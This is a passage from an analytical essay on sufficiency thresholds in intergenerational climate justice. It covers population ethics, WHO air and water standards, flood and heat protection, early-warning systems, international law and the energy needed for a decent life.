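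Lexical priority also rules out the usual way of evaluating risky policies, which is to give each outcome a score and choose the policy with the highest expected score. Adler and colleagues show that no such scores exist if gains above the line also count for something. Suppose Mara is below the line, at any level between 9 and 10, and everyone else is above it, at either 11 or 12. For each of Mara's levels, the outcomes with the others at 11 and at 12 have different scores, which form the ends of an interval. No two of these intervals can overlap, because even a tiny loss to Mara outweighs everyone else's gain. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that no other interval contains, so there must be at least as many fractions as levels between 9 and 10. This is impossible because fractions can be listed one by one and the levels can't.

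Both the headcount rule and a rule that ignores gains above the line can use expected scores. This matters for computer models because most are built to find the policy with the highest score.

Expected shortfall can be the same for one shared disaster as for several scattered ones. Suppose 100 people live by the river and face either a 10 per cent chance of one flood that ruins them all, or small floods that are certain to ruin ten of them at random. The expected shortfall is 80 units either way. Adler and colleagues think it reasonable to be indifferent, since each person's prospects are the same. They contrast this with an approach by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, which favours the shared flood because the neighbours then end up equal. If a ruined town can't look after its own people, victims of the shared flood would end up with less than 2, and the expected shortfall would already reflect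 this reason to prefer the small floods.

### The non-identity problem

The woman by the river exists whatever her town decides, but the existence of most people who will live in the next century depends on large decisions made today. An energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. After a few generations, two different energy policies would produce largely different populations.

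Our policies affect who is born, and this creates what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose we use up a resource and leave people in 2150 with hard lives that are still worth living. If we had conserved it, those particular people would never have been born. We have not made them worse off than they would have been, so it is unclear how we have harmed them.

Some philosophers have tried to play down the non-identity problem in the case of climate change. *Climate change, intergenerational justice, and the non-identity effect* rejects one such attempt, by Jörg Tremmel, and argues that how much climate policy changes who is born depends on which policies we compare.

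In *Enough for the Future*, Meyer and Roser (2009) respond by changing the definition of harm. An action is ordinarily said to harm someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Under their threshold definition, it also harms her if it causes her life to fall below a specified level, whatever would have happened otherwise. If our policy leaves the people of 2150 without safe water, we have therefore harmed them, even though they would not have existed without it.

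Meyer and Roser test the definition on a choice about having a child. A woman has an illness that would give any child she conceives now a slight disability, though the child's life would be well above the threshold. After three months of treatment, she could conceive a child without the disability. On the threshold definition, she doesn't owe it to her child to wait, because the child she would have now would be above the threshold and could not have been born any other way. Her own interests and those of other people may still give her good reasons to wait, and perhaps even an obligation.

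Meyer and Roser keep both definitions, so that an action harms someone if it meets either test. Oddly, this means our emissions can harm one person but not another who lives in the same climate and is equally well off. For example, two neighbours in 2090 might both have 20 units because of warming. One was born in 2020 and would otherwise have had 40, so our emissions harmed her. The other was conceived in 2060 and would not have existed under a different policy. We did not harm her, because she is above the line.

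Who counts as harmed depends heavily on where the threshold is set. If it is as high as Crisp's eighty years of high-quality life, most parents in history harmed their children by having them. If it is as low as bare survival, we could leave later generations miserable without harming anyone not yet conceived.

### Enough for later generations

Meyer and Roser defend lexical priority between generations for people below a threshold, partly because the alternatives do worse. For people alive at the same time, they find the priority view plausible and don't think a threshold is obviously the right principle.

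One alternative is to define the threshold by comparison with other people. If it requires only that future people not be much worse off than their contemporaries, we could leave them all equally destitute. If it requires only that they be no worse off than we are, a very poor generation would have no duty to help its successors reach a decent standard. Meyer and Roser let comparisons play some part in setting the threshold, but think it must depend mainly on how well people live in absolute terms.

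They reject the priority view because the number of future people makes the problem in Crisp's chocolate case much worse. A prioritarian who values well-being by its square root would lower someone alive today from 12 units to 7 to give 733 future people, already at 20, an extra hundredth of a unit each. Lexical priority for people below the minimum rules out this trade.

This advantage depends on most future people having enough anyway. If billions of them will be below the threshold, lexical priority requires us to give up everything we have above it, as long as doing so brings them any closer to it. Cases like Widerquist's thousandth patient would then arise in every later century. If we judge outcomes by the total shortfall, we may even have to drop below the threshold ourselves.

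Meyer and Roser's argument from ignorance is stronger. We can't predict the technology of 2150 or how people will choose to live, so we can't say who will be better off than whom, or by how much, but we can be fairly sure that people will need to drink and eat. *Basic Needs and Sufficiency* defends a theory based on this idea, in which each generation should enable later ones to meet needs such as drinkable water, food and health care. But Timmer notes in *Intergenerational justice and freedom from deprivation* that such a theory faces an added difficulty, because its threshold has to be valid for different generations. The need for water easily meets this requirement, but the need to take part in social life is harder to specify for a society we can't imagine.

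Meyer and Roser add that some common arguments for equality lose their force when applied across generations. Narrowing the gap between rich and poor citizens may stop the rich from dominating the poor, but no transfer of money can give people in 2150 power over us or reduce their envy of us in a way that affects us. Meyer and Roser also think that equality across generations would require an extremely powerful world state, though they concede that even a modest minimum might need stable global institutions.

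We may still owe future people more than the minimum. Suppose a generation inherits resources that would let it and its successors live at a wellbeing level of 40. It lives at 70 instead and leaves its successors at 10, which is enough to meet the minimum. They may owe their existence to this choice, but we can still say that the earlier generation exploited them by taking more than its fair share. Similarly, someone who demands a drowning man's house in exchange for a rope wrongs him, even if he gladly accepts.

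A defender of sufficiency could raise the threshold until it rules out such bargains. But the threshold would then depend on what counts as a fair share, and so on how much there was to divide, which would make it in effect a principle of equality. Meyer and Roser instead allow that we may have further duties to future people that are not duties of justice.

### Richer descendants

If economic growth continues, people a century from now may on average be much richer than we are. Many economists take this as a reason to discount benefits to them, and climate models often include such a discount. Cutting emissions then looks like a transfer from poorer people today to richer people in the future.

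Heikkinen (2026), in *Equality and the Future*, observes that the existence of better-off future people makes human history as a whole more unequal. For egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself, that seems to be a reason against creating those people.

Sufficientarians avoid both problems by looking at individuals instead of averages. Suppose the minimum is 10 units, two people alive today have 9 and 20, and two people a century from now will have 5 and 60. The later pair are more than twice as well off on average. A policy to limit warming would take 2 units from someone today and raise the poorer descendant from 5 to 9. Without it, the total shortfall is 1 + 5 = 6. With it, the shortfall falls to 2 if the units come from the richer person today, but only to 4 if they come from the poorer one. The rule favours the policy in either case, and favours taking the units from the richer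 person.

Our sacrifice would be unnecessary if the descendant with 60 helped the one with 5, but we can't ensure this, and inequality today gives us little reason to expect it.

Growth weakens the sufficientarian case for cutting emissions only if it lifts the poorest above the line and keeps them there despite the warming. If it does, the case may disappear. Suppose warming lowered the well-being of everyone alive in 2150 from 40 to 15, still above the line. On the negative thesis, they would have no complaint of justice about losing more than half of their well-being. A sufficientarian who rejects that result must give some weight to losses above the line.

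### When the number of people varies

A climate policy can also affect how many people there will be. To compare populations of different sizes, philosophers assign zero wellbeing to a life that is neither better nor worse than having no experiences. Total utilitarianism then implies Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that any population with excellent lives is worse than some much larger population with lives barely worth living, because the larger population has more total wellbeing.

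Meyer and Roser point out that the priority view has the same implication if we add up its scores over different possible populations, and that a sufficiency threshold avoids it. The shortfall rule does avoid it, since each extra person at level 1 adds 9 units of shortfall. But the rule has other unwelcome results. Adding twenty people at 9 creates a shortfall of 20, while adding one person at −5, whose life is worse than nothing, creates a shortfall of 15. Adding the person with the terrible life is therefore better under the rule, a result philosophers call the "sadistic conclusion". An empty world also has no shortfall, so the rule ranks it above any world in which even one person is at 9.

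The headcount rule has the opposite fault. It ranks a billion people at exactly 10 above a million people at 1,000, regardless of how many others are destitute.

Meyer and Roser avoid these results because they don't rank possible populations and ask only what we owe to the people who will exist. They accept that justice, on this view, can't explain why there should be any future people. *Why intergenerational sufficientarianism is not enough* (2024) argues that no precise version of intergenerational sufficientarianism has all the benefits its supporters claim. The shortfall rule illustrates the difficulty, since the feature that lets it avoid the repugnant conclusion also leads it to the sadistic conclusion.

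Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, try a different approach, in which some populations can't be ranked. Their "threshold" is the margin by which one population must beat another of a different size to count as better, not a level at which people have enough.

They first choose a critical level, α, and score a population by adding up w − α for everyone in it. Population A, with n people, is at least as good as population B, with m people, if

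score of A − score of B ≥ h(|n − m|),

where h is the required margin. The margin is zero when the two populations are the same size. (A variant requires the difference to exceed the margin.)

Suppose the critical level is 2 and the margin is 2 for each person by which the populations differ. Ten people at 50 score 10 × (50 − 2) = 480, and 1,000 people at 1 score 1,000 × (1 − 2) = −1,000. The difference of 1,480 is smaller than the margin of 2 × 990 = 1,980, so neither population is better, and the rule avoids the repugnant conclusion.

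Without a margin, the same critical level would lead to the sadistic conclusion that adding one person at −10 is better than adding 100 people at 1, because the first lowers the score by only 12 and the second lowers it by 100. With the margin, the rule doesn't rank adding the one person higher, because the difference of 88 is less than the required 198. The rule also satisfies the "mere addition" principle, which says that adding people whose lives are worth living never makes an outcome worse. Bossert and colleagues show that any rule with a positive critical level α achieves all three results if the margin is at least α for each extra person.

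A fixed margin is not enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. With a critical level of zero and a margin of 5, a population of 505 people at wellbeing level 1 is better than one of ten people at level 50. Bossert and colleagues' stated condition for critical levels of zero or below would allow this rule, so the condition needs to be stricter.

The rule avoids the repugnant conclusion only in a weak sense. Most people who find that conclusion repugnant think the ten excellent lives are better than the 1,000 poor ones, but the rule does not imply this. The algebra shows that no rule of this type can rank the ten lives as better while meeting all three conditions, as long as the larger population has higher total well-being and all its members have lives worth living. Such a rule can at most leave the two populations unranked.

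It also doesn't protect a minimum. When two populations are the same size, it compares only their totals, so it would help Ines before Mara. The rankings in Bossert and colleagues' earlier paper do give priority to people below a sufficiency line.

The gaps in the ranking can also leave a government without guidance on ordinary choices. Suppose one climate policy would lead to nine billion people at level 6, and another to ten billion at 5.5. With a critical level of 2 and a margin of 2 per person, the scores are 36 billion and 35 billion. The difference of 1 billion is less than the required margin of 2 billion, so the rule doesn't rank the two policies.

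## What would a minimum of clean air, safe water and protection from extreme weather consist of?

A ministry needs a minimum it can measure, unlike the abstract units in philosophers' examples. United Nations agencies have set standards for air and drinking water and counted the people whose air or water doesn't meet them. No agency has set a comparable standard for protection from floods, storms and heat, though the UN aims to provide one part of it, warnings, to everyone on Earth by the end of 2027.

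### Air, where no level is known to be safe

The main air standard, published by the World Health Organization (WHO), is for fine particles, known as PM2.5 because they measure 2.5 micrometres across or less. They come largely from burning fuel and vegetation, and people breathe them deep into their lungs. The WHO's *Global air quality guidelines* (2021) recommend a yearly average of no more than 5 micrograms per cubic metre, with interim targets of 35, 25, 15 and 10 for places with dirtier air. These levels are not legally binding (AirClim, *WHO Air Quality Guidelines*).

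WHO estimates that 99 per cent of people live where air pollution exceeds its guideline limits, the main standard for clean air. But State of Global Air (2025), an international survey of pollution and health, finds that 36 per cent of people, or roughly 2.9 billion, live where fine particles exceed WHO's loosest interim target of 35 micrograms per cubic metre. It attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, including 4.9 million to outdoor fine particles.

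These counts depend on where the monitors are. WHO (2026) compiles ground-level yearly averages meant to represent a whole city or town, so a family beside a motorway may breathe much worse air than the city average. Outdoor averages also exclude indoor smoke, and State of Global Air estimates that almost 2.6 billion people are exposed to pollution from cooking with solid fuels at home.

WHO's experts counted any increase in the long-term risk of death as harmful and looked for the lowest level of pollution at which studies could detect one. They did not find a level at which the harm stops. From each of the five studies that included the cleanest air, they took the level that only 5 per cent of participants were below. The average was 4.2 micrograms. Two of those studies had found no effect at such low levels, and replacing them with the next two raised the average to 4.9. The experts settled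 on "no more than 5".

The threshold is therefore roughly the lowest level for which there is evidence of harm. Across all the studies, each extra 10 micrograms is associated with about 8 per cent more deaths, and the risk seems to rise more steeply at low levels than at high ones. A separate analysis of 41 groups of people found that risk rose in a nearly straight line from 2.4 to 80 micrograms. Someone who breathes air with 4 micrograms is probably still losing a little health, so this threshold differs from one for nutrition, where more food eventually brings no benefit.

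Suppose 1,000 people a year would die in a certain town if its air just met the guideline. WHO's own projections, which assume a straight line, imply these figures:

| Yearly average (micrograms per cubic metre) | WHO's name for the level | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Interim target 1 | 1,240 |
| 25 | Interim target 2 | 1,160 |
| 15 | Interim target 3 | 1,080 |
| 10 | Interim target 4 | 1,040 |
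| 5 | Guideline | 1,000 |

Suppose there are two such towns, one at 35 micrograms and one at 7, and the government can afford either to bring the first down to 25 or to bring the second down to 5. The first project prevents 80 deaths a year and the second prevents 16. Under the headcount rule, the government would fund the second, because only that project brings a town within the guideline. The second project would save as many lives as the first only if each microgram removed near the guideline prevented five times as many deaths as one removed near 30.

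The choice is harder if the same money buys an equal cut of 2 micrograms in either town. On a straight line, the cut prevents 16 deaths in each. If the risk really is steeper at low levels, it prevents more deaths in the cleaner town, whose residents are already safer. Saving the most lives then conflicts with helping the people in the worst air. A utilitarian would clean the cleaner town, while someone who squares each person's shortfall in micrograms would clean the dirtier one. (The steeper curve doesn't settle the matter even for the utilitarian, because the percentages apply to existing death rates, and a smoky town may have a higher death rate for other reasons.)

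If the minimum is set at 5, "enough first" gives little guidance, because 99 per cent of people breathe air worse than that. A government could instead guarantee 35 soon and treat the lower targets as later thresholds, much as Huseby uses two thresholds for well-being. It would have to admit that 35 isn't safe, since the table shows 24 per cent more deaths at that level than at the guideline. It would also do better to measure progress by the deaths it prevents than by the number of towns that meet a target.

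A more radical reply is that people need enough health, and that the air standard is only a means to it. This avoids the problem of where to set a threshold for air quality, but it also removes the reason to single out air. State of Global Air ranks air pollution second to high blood pressure among the risk factors for early death, and a health ministry might protect more people by handing out blood pressure tablets. Air is still different because nobody can buy their own supply outdoors, and much of the pollution comes from other people's engines and chimneys. This seems a good reason for a separate guarantee, though it relies on the idea that polluting someone else's air is wrong, as well as on sufficiency.

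WHO's *New SDG data shows stalled progress on air pollution and health* (2026) reports that fine-particle levels fell worldwide until 2020 and have hardly changed since. Asia has the dirtiest air but has improved the most, while Africa's air has stayed about the same for a decade. According to UNRIC's *In Europe only Andorra, Estonia and Iceland meet WHO guidelines*, only 14 per cent of the cities surveyed by the air-monitoring company IQAir met the guideline in 2025, down from 17 per cent a year earlier. Wildfire smoke is part of the reason. In its bulletin on air quality and climate, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO 2026) expects the guideline to become steadily harder to meet as extreme fire weather increases.

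### Water, and how far people carry it

WHO and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, jointly monitor drinking water against a standard called "safely managed". The water must come from a protected source such as a pipe or a covered well, be available at home whenever the household needs it, and be free of faecal bacteria and the most important chemical contaminants. UNICEF's *1 in 4 people globally still lack access to safe drinking water* (2025) reports that 2.1 billion people lacked such a supply in 2024, and that 106 million of them drank untreated water from rivers, lakes and other surface sources.

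That definition gives no quantity. UN guidance on the human right to water suggests 50 to 100 litres per person per day, from a source within a kilometre and no more than 30 minutes away. Relief agencies work to a minimum of 15 litres in emergencies. Distance largely determines how much water people collect. WHO's guide *Domestic water quantity, service level and health* (2020) estimates that people who have to walk several hundred metres for water seldom collect more than about 20 litres each. Fifty litres weigh 50 kilograms, so a family of five would have to carry a quarter of a tonne home every day. In practice, guaranteeing 50 litres per person requires a tap at home or very close to it.

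A household needs every item on this list, and plenty of one doesn't make up for the lack of another. Chambers and Ye's theorem describes this kind of standard, which has the headcount rule's usual fault of ignoring improvements that leave people below the minimum. Suppose a programme gave all 106 million people who drink surface water a clean, covered well 20 minutes from home. Many children would escape serious illness, but the official count of 2.1 billion would not fall, because the water would still not be at home. Installing a chlorinator on a city's contaminated pipes could reduce the count by millions.

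WHO and UNICEF partly correct for this by publishing a ladder of five service levels. The highest is safely managed water, followed by "basic" water, from a protected source within a 30-minute round trip; "limited" water, which takes longer to fetch; unprotected wells and springs; and surface water. The family with the new well moves up several levels. A government that reported only the highest level would have no incentive to help that family.

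A threshold suits the quantity of water better than it suits air. Once people have enough water for drinking, cooking and washing, more does little for their health. The case for a threshold is less clear for water quality. WHO's limit for arsenic, 10 micrograms per litre, is provisional because arsenic is difficult to remove below that level, and some risk probably remains there.

### Protection from extreme weather is a minimum of security

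A minimum of protection from extreme weather has to be a limit on how likely people are to lose their lives, health or homes. It can't be a daily amount that an inspector can check, such as 50 litres of water per person. Nor does a lack of past damage show that someone is protected, because a woman whose house has stayed dry for thirty years may have had no flood protection and simply been lucky.

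Dutch flood law sets a limit on individual risk. By 2050, nobody who lives behind a dyke should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood in any year, or about 1 in 1,250 over an eighty-year life. Some dykes must meet a stricter standard because a breach there would kill many people at once or do enormous economic damage. The law thus secures a minimum for each person before it considers total benefits. Because it tolerates a small risk, it also avoids the problem that tiny probabilities pose for lexical priority. But 1 in 100,000 is a political choice, and a poor delta country could not afford to meet it quickly.

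A minimum for protection from heat is harder to quantify. WHO's *Housing and health guidelines* (2018) recommend keeping homes at 18°C or more in cold weather but set no upper limit for hot weather. A temperature that a healthy young adult can bear may kill an elderly person, particularly in humid air. Guaranteeing everyone a room that stays cool enough, at home or within reach, makes more sense than setting a single temperature limit.

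Cooling saves many lives. *Adapting to Climate Change* (Barreca, Clay and colleagues, 2016) found that the effect of very hot days on deaths in the United States fell by about 75 per cent over the twentieth century, and that home air conditioning explained nearly all of the fall. *Heat-related mortality in Europe during 2023 and the role of adaptation in protecting health* (Gallo, Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues, 2024) estimated that heat killed more than 47,000 people in Europe in 2023, and that the toll would have been 80 per cent higher if people had been as vulnerable as they were at the start of the century. A minimum without cooling would omit the best-documented protection, and the electricity used for cooling is part of the energy people need for a decent life. These results don't show that every home needs an air conditioner, since shade, insulation and visits to elderly people also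 help.

To be protected from storms, people need somewhere safe to go. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, another very powerful storm, killed about 3,400 there in 2007. Between the two storms, the country built shelters and embankments and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to spread warnings. The storms struck different stretches of coast, so these measures may not explain the whole difference, but they probably explain most of it.

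### Early warning as a public service

Governments can provide warnings more quickly than any other part of this minimum. A full warning system covers several kinds of hazard. It alerts people to approaching dangerous weather and gives governments, communities and individuals information on how to reduce the harm (WMO, 2023). Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026) reports that 136 countries, 70 per cent of the total, now say they have such a system, 17 more than in March 2025. A tea farmer in Rwanda's Karongi district heard through her cooperative, text messages and local radio that heavy rain was expected within 48 hours, which gave her time to strengthen her terraces, clear the water channels and store her dried leaves.

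According to the UN report behind these figures, deaths from disasters are 6.1 times as high in countries with limited or moderate warning systems as in countries with substantial or comprehensive ones. That comparison almost certainly overstates the effect of warnings alone, because countries with good forecasts also tend to be richer, with stronger houses, better roads and more hospitals. Researchers would have to compare similar places hit by similar storms to isolate the effect of a warning.

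Coverage looks different when counted by people rather than by countries. NewsNext's *One in five people still lack early warning systems* (2026), which draws on the same UN report, says that 20 per cent of the world's people have no access to any warning system, and that more than a third are unable to take protective action. Among people who receive a warning, 71 per cent act on it in high-income countries, compared with only 48 per cent in low-income countries. Even if a government in a low-income country warned everyone, about half might not act, perhaps because they have no transport or shelter, or fear that their homes will be burgled.

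A minimum of protection from extreme weather should ensure that everyone can reach safety, not just that everyone receives a warning. A text message is enough to warn people, but helping them reach safety also requires the state to pay for buses, shelters and people who knock on doors. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, seems to have this broader minimum in mind, since he wants finance to cover the whole chain from forecasting to volunteers.

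Guterres has called for early warnings to become a permanent public service, and there is a good economic case for that. Once a weather office has made a forecast, telling one more village costs very little, but a company that sold forecasts would have no reason to reach people who can't pay. A project funded by donors for three years is also a poor way to protect people from a flood that may come in the tenth year. Some of the work is very local. *Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026) describes Raquel Izarra, who measures rainfall from the roof of her home in a suburb of Lima twice a day in the rainy season.

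Measurements like hers are scarcest where people most need them. Guterres pointed out that some European countries have more weather stations of the required standard than all of Africa, and better forecasting software, including AI, can't fully make up for missing observations. According to NewsNext, the yearly toll of dead and missing between 2015 and 2025 was 0.8 per 100,000 people worldwide, 2.0 in Africa and 2.8 in small island states. The current El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall across much of the world, is testing these systems. WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) reports devastating floods and droughts, and says that UN agencies are using forecasts to protect people in advance.

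### What the law requires

On 28 July 2022 the UN General Assembly recognised a human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, by 161 votes to none with eight abstentions. The resolution is not legally binding and sets no numerical standard for particulate pollution, the quantity of water or flood risk.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, went further in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It held that general international law, as well as climate treaties, requires states to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that breaches this duty may owe reparation to others. It also treated a healthy environment as necessary for enjoying other human rights. Advisory opinions aren't binding either, but IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) describes this one as a clear legal benchmark for state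 conduct.

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly passed a resolution, led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, that calls on all states to comply with the duties the court had identified. The vote was 141 to eight, with 28 abstentions. The United States had voted for the right to a healthy environment in 2022 but voted against this resolution, along with Russia and Saudi Arabia. States seem more willing to support a right when nobody has specified who must do what. The text was weaker than its sponsors had hoped, and The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026) reports that major emitters had pressed for it to be toned down. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) still treats the vote as important because it records what states believe international law requires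 of them.

Courts have been more willing to order governments to plan than to say how much protection is enough. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women who argued that heatwaves threatened their health. It held that Switzerland had violated their rights by failing to set adequate limits on its emissions, but left the choice of measures to the Swiss government. In January 2026, a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change, and had treated them worse than people in the European Netherlands without good reason. The judges could find unequal treatment by comparing the islanders' protection with what other Dutch citizens already had, without defining an absolute minimum.

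Human rights lawyers have a similar dispute about priority. The main treaty on economic and social rights requires states to realise them progressively, using the maximum of their available resources. In 1990 the UN committee that oversees the treaty added that each right has a minimum core, an essential level that states must secure first. A state that fails to do so must show that it has made every effort to use all its available resources to meet that level. For water, the core includes enough safe water for personal and household use to prevent disease. This is close to lexical priority, except that a state is excused if it lacks the means.

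South Africa's Constitutional Court rejected the minimum core in *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (2009). Johannesburg gave each household 6,000 free litres of water a month, which comes to 25 litres per person a day in a household of eight and half that in a household of sixteen. Residents of Soweto asked for 50 litres per person a day. One court agreed, and an appeal court reduced the figure to 42. The Constitutional Court restored the city's policy. It said that what people need depends on their circumstances, that judges are badly placed to pick a quantity, and that the government's duty was to take reasonable steps and keep reviewing them.

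The judges' point about institutions was reasonable, since a water department knows more than a court about pipes and budgets. But if the duty is only to take reasonable steps, a family with 12 litres of water a day can demand very little. A legislature could avoid this problem by setting the minimum amount of water in law and leaving the courts to enforce it.

Weather warnings and about 20 litres of safe water are cheap enough to belong in the core almost everywhere. A yearly average of 5 micrograms can't belong there when 99 per cent of people breathe air that fails to meet it, and neither can flood protection like the Dutch dykes, which took generations to build. These are duties to realise over time, and the interim air targets can serve as stages for cleaner air. Governments could label anything expensive a long-term duty and postpone it indefinitely, so these duties need deadlines.

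### When one minimum competes with another

A policy that brings people up to one of these minimums can push them, or others, below another. Coal smoke contains sulphur, which forms particles that damage the lungs but also reflect sunlight. Filtering it out cleans the air within days but lets the planet warm slightly faster, which increases dangerous heat. WMO (2026) concludes that governments can't deal with air quality and climate separately. In this case they can largely avoid the conflict by cutting greenhouse gases along with sulphur.

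Applying a minimum sometimes requires a way to combine several shortfalls. Suppose a city of ten people wants to move a coal-fired power station. Four residents live beside it and lack only clean air. Two others live in a riverside settlement and lack safe water and flood protection. The remaining four have enough of everything. Moving the power station to the riverside would give clean air to the four who now live beside it, but take it from the two by the river. The same problem arises with a data centre's generators.

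| | People short of at least one good | Total number of shortfalls | Shortfalls among people short of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| After the move | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The move looks excellent if we count people with any shortfall, and good if we count shortfalls. It looks bad if we count only the shortfalls of people who lack at least two goods. Alkire and Foster (2011), in *Counting and multidimensional poverty measurement*, developed the general method behind the last column, in which officials first choose how many shortfalls make a person poor and then add up the shortfalls of the poor. The UN's Multidimensional Poverty Index, which includes drinking water and cooking fuel, uses this method. The method makes the choice of cutoff explicit, but officials still have to make that choice. In this example, the last column seems to capture the problem with the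 move, which adds a third shortfall for people who already have two. Used alone, though, it would leave out the four people beside the old site, however bad their air became.

Another option is to measure shortfalls in all three by the deaths they cause. WHO attributes 1.4 million deaths in 2019 to unsafe water, sanitation and hygiene, far fewer than any recent estimate for air pollution. But we can't infer from the number of deaths a problem causes how many a given budget would prevent, and a count of deaths omits the hours a girl spends carrying water when she could be at school. It also combines the separate minimums back into one total, so enough clean air for some people could make up for the loss of safe water by others.

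A stricter rule would forbid any policy that pushes someone below any minimum. The history of wells in Bangladesh suggests that this is too strict. From the 1970s, aid agencies and households there sank millions of tube wells so that people could stop drinking pond water full of bacteria. Many of the wells turned out to draw groundwater that naturally contained arsenic. *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (Smith, Lingas and Rahman, 2000) estimated that between 35 million and 77 million people were at risk. A ban on making anyone's water worse in any respect might have stopped the wells and left children drinking from the ponds.

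A duty to check for such losses and put them right would have served people better. The agencies could have tested for arsenic from the start, and dug deeper wells or treated the water where they found it. Around 2000, the government and its partners began testing some five million wells. They painted the spouts red if the water exceeded the national limit of 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre and green if it didn't, so that families could switch to a neighbour's well. A well with 30 micrograms per litre was therefore painted green, although its water contained three times as much arsenic as WHO's guideline allows.

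## Who may still emit, and who pays, when everyone must have enough?

Pumping water, cooling a room and cooking without smoke all take energy, and about four-fifths of the world's energy still comes from coal, oil and gas. If governments cap total emissions, they have to decide whose emissions take priority. Somebody also has to pay for the cuts, protection against the warming that happens anyway, and the damage that warming causes.

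### Subsistence and luxury emissions

In the early 1990s, many economists advised cutting greenhouse gases wherever it cost least. Suppose a farmer and a sports car owner could each avoid a tonne of emissions, the farmer by giving up rice worth $20 and the car owner by giving up driving worth $100 to him. The cheapest plan is to cut the rice, but the rice is valued at only $20 partly because the people who eat it are too poor to pay more.

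The American philosopher Henry Shue objected to this way of choosing. His *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) distinguished emissions that people can't avoid in meeting vital needs from emissions that serve only comfort or pleasure. On this view, it is unfair to make poor people give up necessities so that richer people can keep luxuries, even if the total cost is lower.

An economist can reply that where the cuts happen is a separate question from who pays for them. If the driver pays the farmer $60 to grow less rice, the farmer can buy food and have money left over. Shue's article also separates how to allocate costs fairly from how to allocate emissions fairly. The objection therefore applies to cheap cuts that nobody pays the farmer for, and to payments that don't replace what he loses, for example because there is no other food to buy. It also applies to markets in emission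 permits. According to Shue's later article *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, the distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions was originally meant to stop such markets from pricing people out of energy when they could afford only fossil fuels.

One weakness of the distinction is that nobody needs emissions for their own sake. A family needs cooked food, and in 1993 a kerosene stove may have been the only way it could afford to cook. If solar power can now do the same job at the same price, the family still needs energy but no longer needs to emit. The later article accepts that clean energy can be made as affordable as fossil fuel, but argues that we still need to distinguish subsistence energy from luxury energy.

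Poor people therefore have a claim to clean energy, which somebody must pay for, and a permit to burn kerosene is only a substitute until it arrives. If an electric stove costs $200 and nobody helps a family buy one, kerosene remains a necessity. *Justifying subsistence emissions, past and present* examines how far Shue's distinction can still justify shielding the poor from the costs of cutting emissions, and treats that protection as a minimum that any climate policy must meet, whatever its other aims. Shue's distinction still applies largely unchanged to rice, cattle and fertiliser, which have no cheap and clean substitute yet.

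### How much energy does a decent life take?

If the energy for a decent life used up everything a safe climate allows, protecting subsistence would conflict with limiting warming. Researchers have estimated that energy for decades. In 1985 José Goldemberg and three colleagues calculated that one kilowatt per person, running continuously, could meet basic needs "and much more". That comes to about 32 gigajoules a year. (A gigajoule is about 278 kilowatt-hours.)

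More recent estimates are lower. In 2020 Joel Millward-Hopkins, Julia Steinberger, Narasimha Rao and Yannick Oswald listed the physical requirements of a decent life, including 15 square metres of floor space per person, 50 litres of clean water a day, between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres of travel a year, health care, schooling, a phone for everyone over ten and a computer for each household. They then added up the energy needed to supply all of this with the most efficient technology available. The average was about 15 gigajoules per person a year, ranging from roughly 13 to 18 between countries because climates and travel distances differ. The total for the world's population in 2050 was 149 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules), at least 60 per cent less than the world uses now.

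Jarmo Kikstra and colleagues reached a similar figure in 2021. They estimated that sustaining a decent standard of living for everyone would take about 156 exajoules of energy a year. Building the missing houses, roads and pipes by 2040 would take about 290 exajoules more in total. In 2024 Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan estimated that decent living for 8.5 billion people would take about 30 per cent of current energy and material use.

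These estimates agree partly because they use similar lists of needs. They describe what is technically possible with well-insulated homes and good public transport everywhere. People in draughty houses an hour's drive from work need far more energy. Emissions also depend on the fuel. Burning coal directly releases about 95 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, so 15 gigajoules per person would mean 1.4 tonnes each, or about 14 billion tonnes for everyone in 2050, more than a third of today's fossil emissions. Gas would release around 8 billion tonnes, and wind and solar power close to zero.

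Meeting a lower minimum adds much less to emissions. Benedikt Bruckner and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lifting more than a billion people out of extreme poverty would raise global carbon emissions by about 2 per cent. That is good evidence against delaying this for the climate's sake, but people just above the extreme poverty line still lack most of what is on the longer list.

Inequality increases the energy needed to secure a minimum for everyone. If the poorest reach a decent standard and everyone else stays as far ahead of them as before, everyone uses more energy. Millward-Hopkins calculated in 2022 that even the amount of inequality people say they consider fair would raise the energy needed for universal decent living by 40 per cent, and that greater inequality could double it. So while clean energy is scarce, even a sufficientarian who sees nothing wrong with inequality above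 the threshold has a reason to care about it, because one person's consumption above the threshold can use up energy that another needs to reach it.

### A floor and a ceiling

Environmentalists often use the word "sufficiency" to mean eco-sufficiency, or limiting consumption to what a good life needs. Sufficientarianism instead sets a floor, and Frankfurt's version explicitly puts no limit on wealth. A society can therefore meet one standard without meeting the other. A village where everyone is hungry and burns almost no fuel may satisfy eco-sufficiency's limit, though its people lack enough. Frankfurt's standard may be satisfied even if some people fly private jets, as long as everyone has enough.

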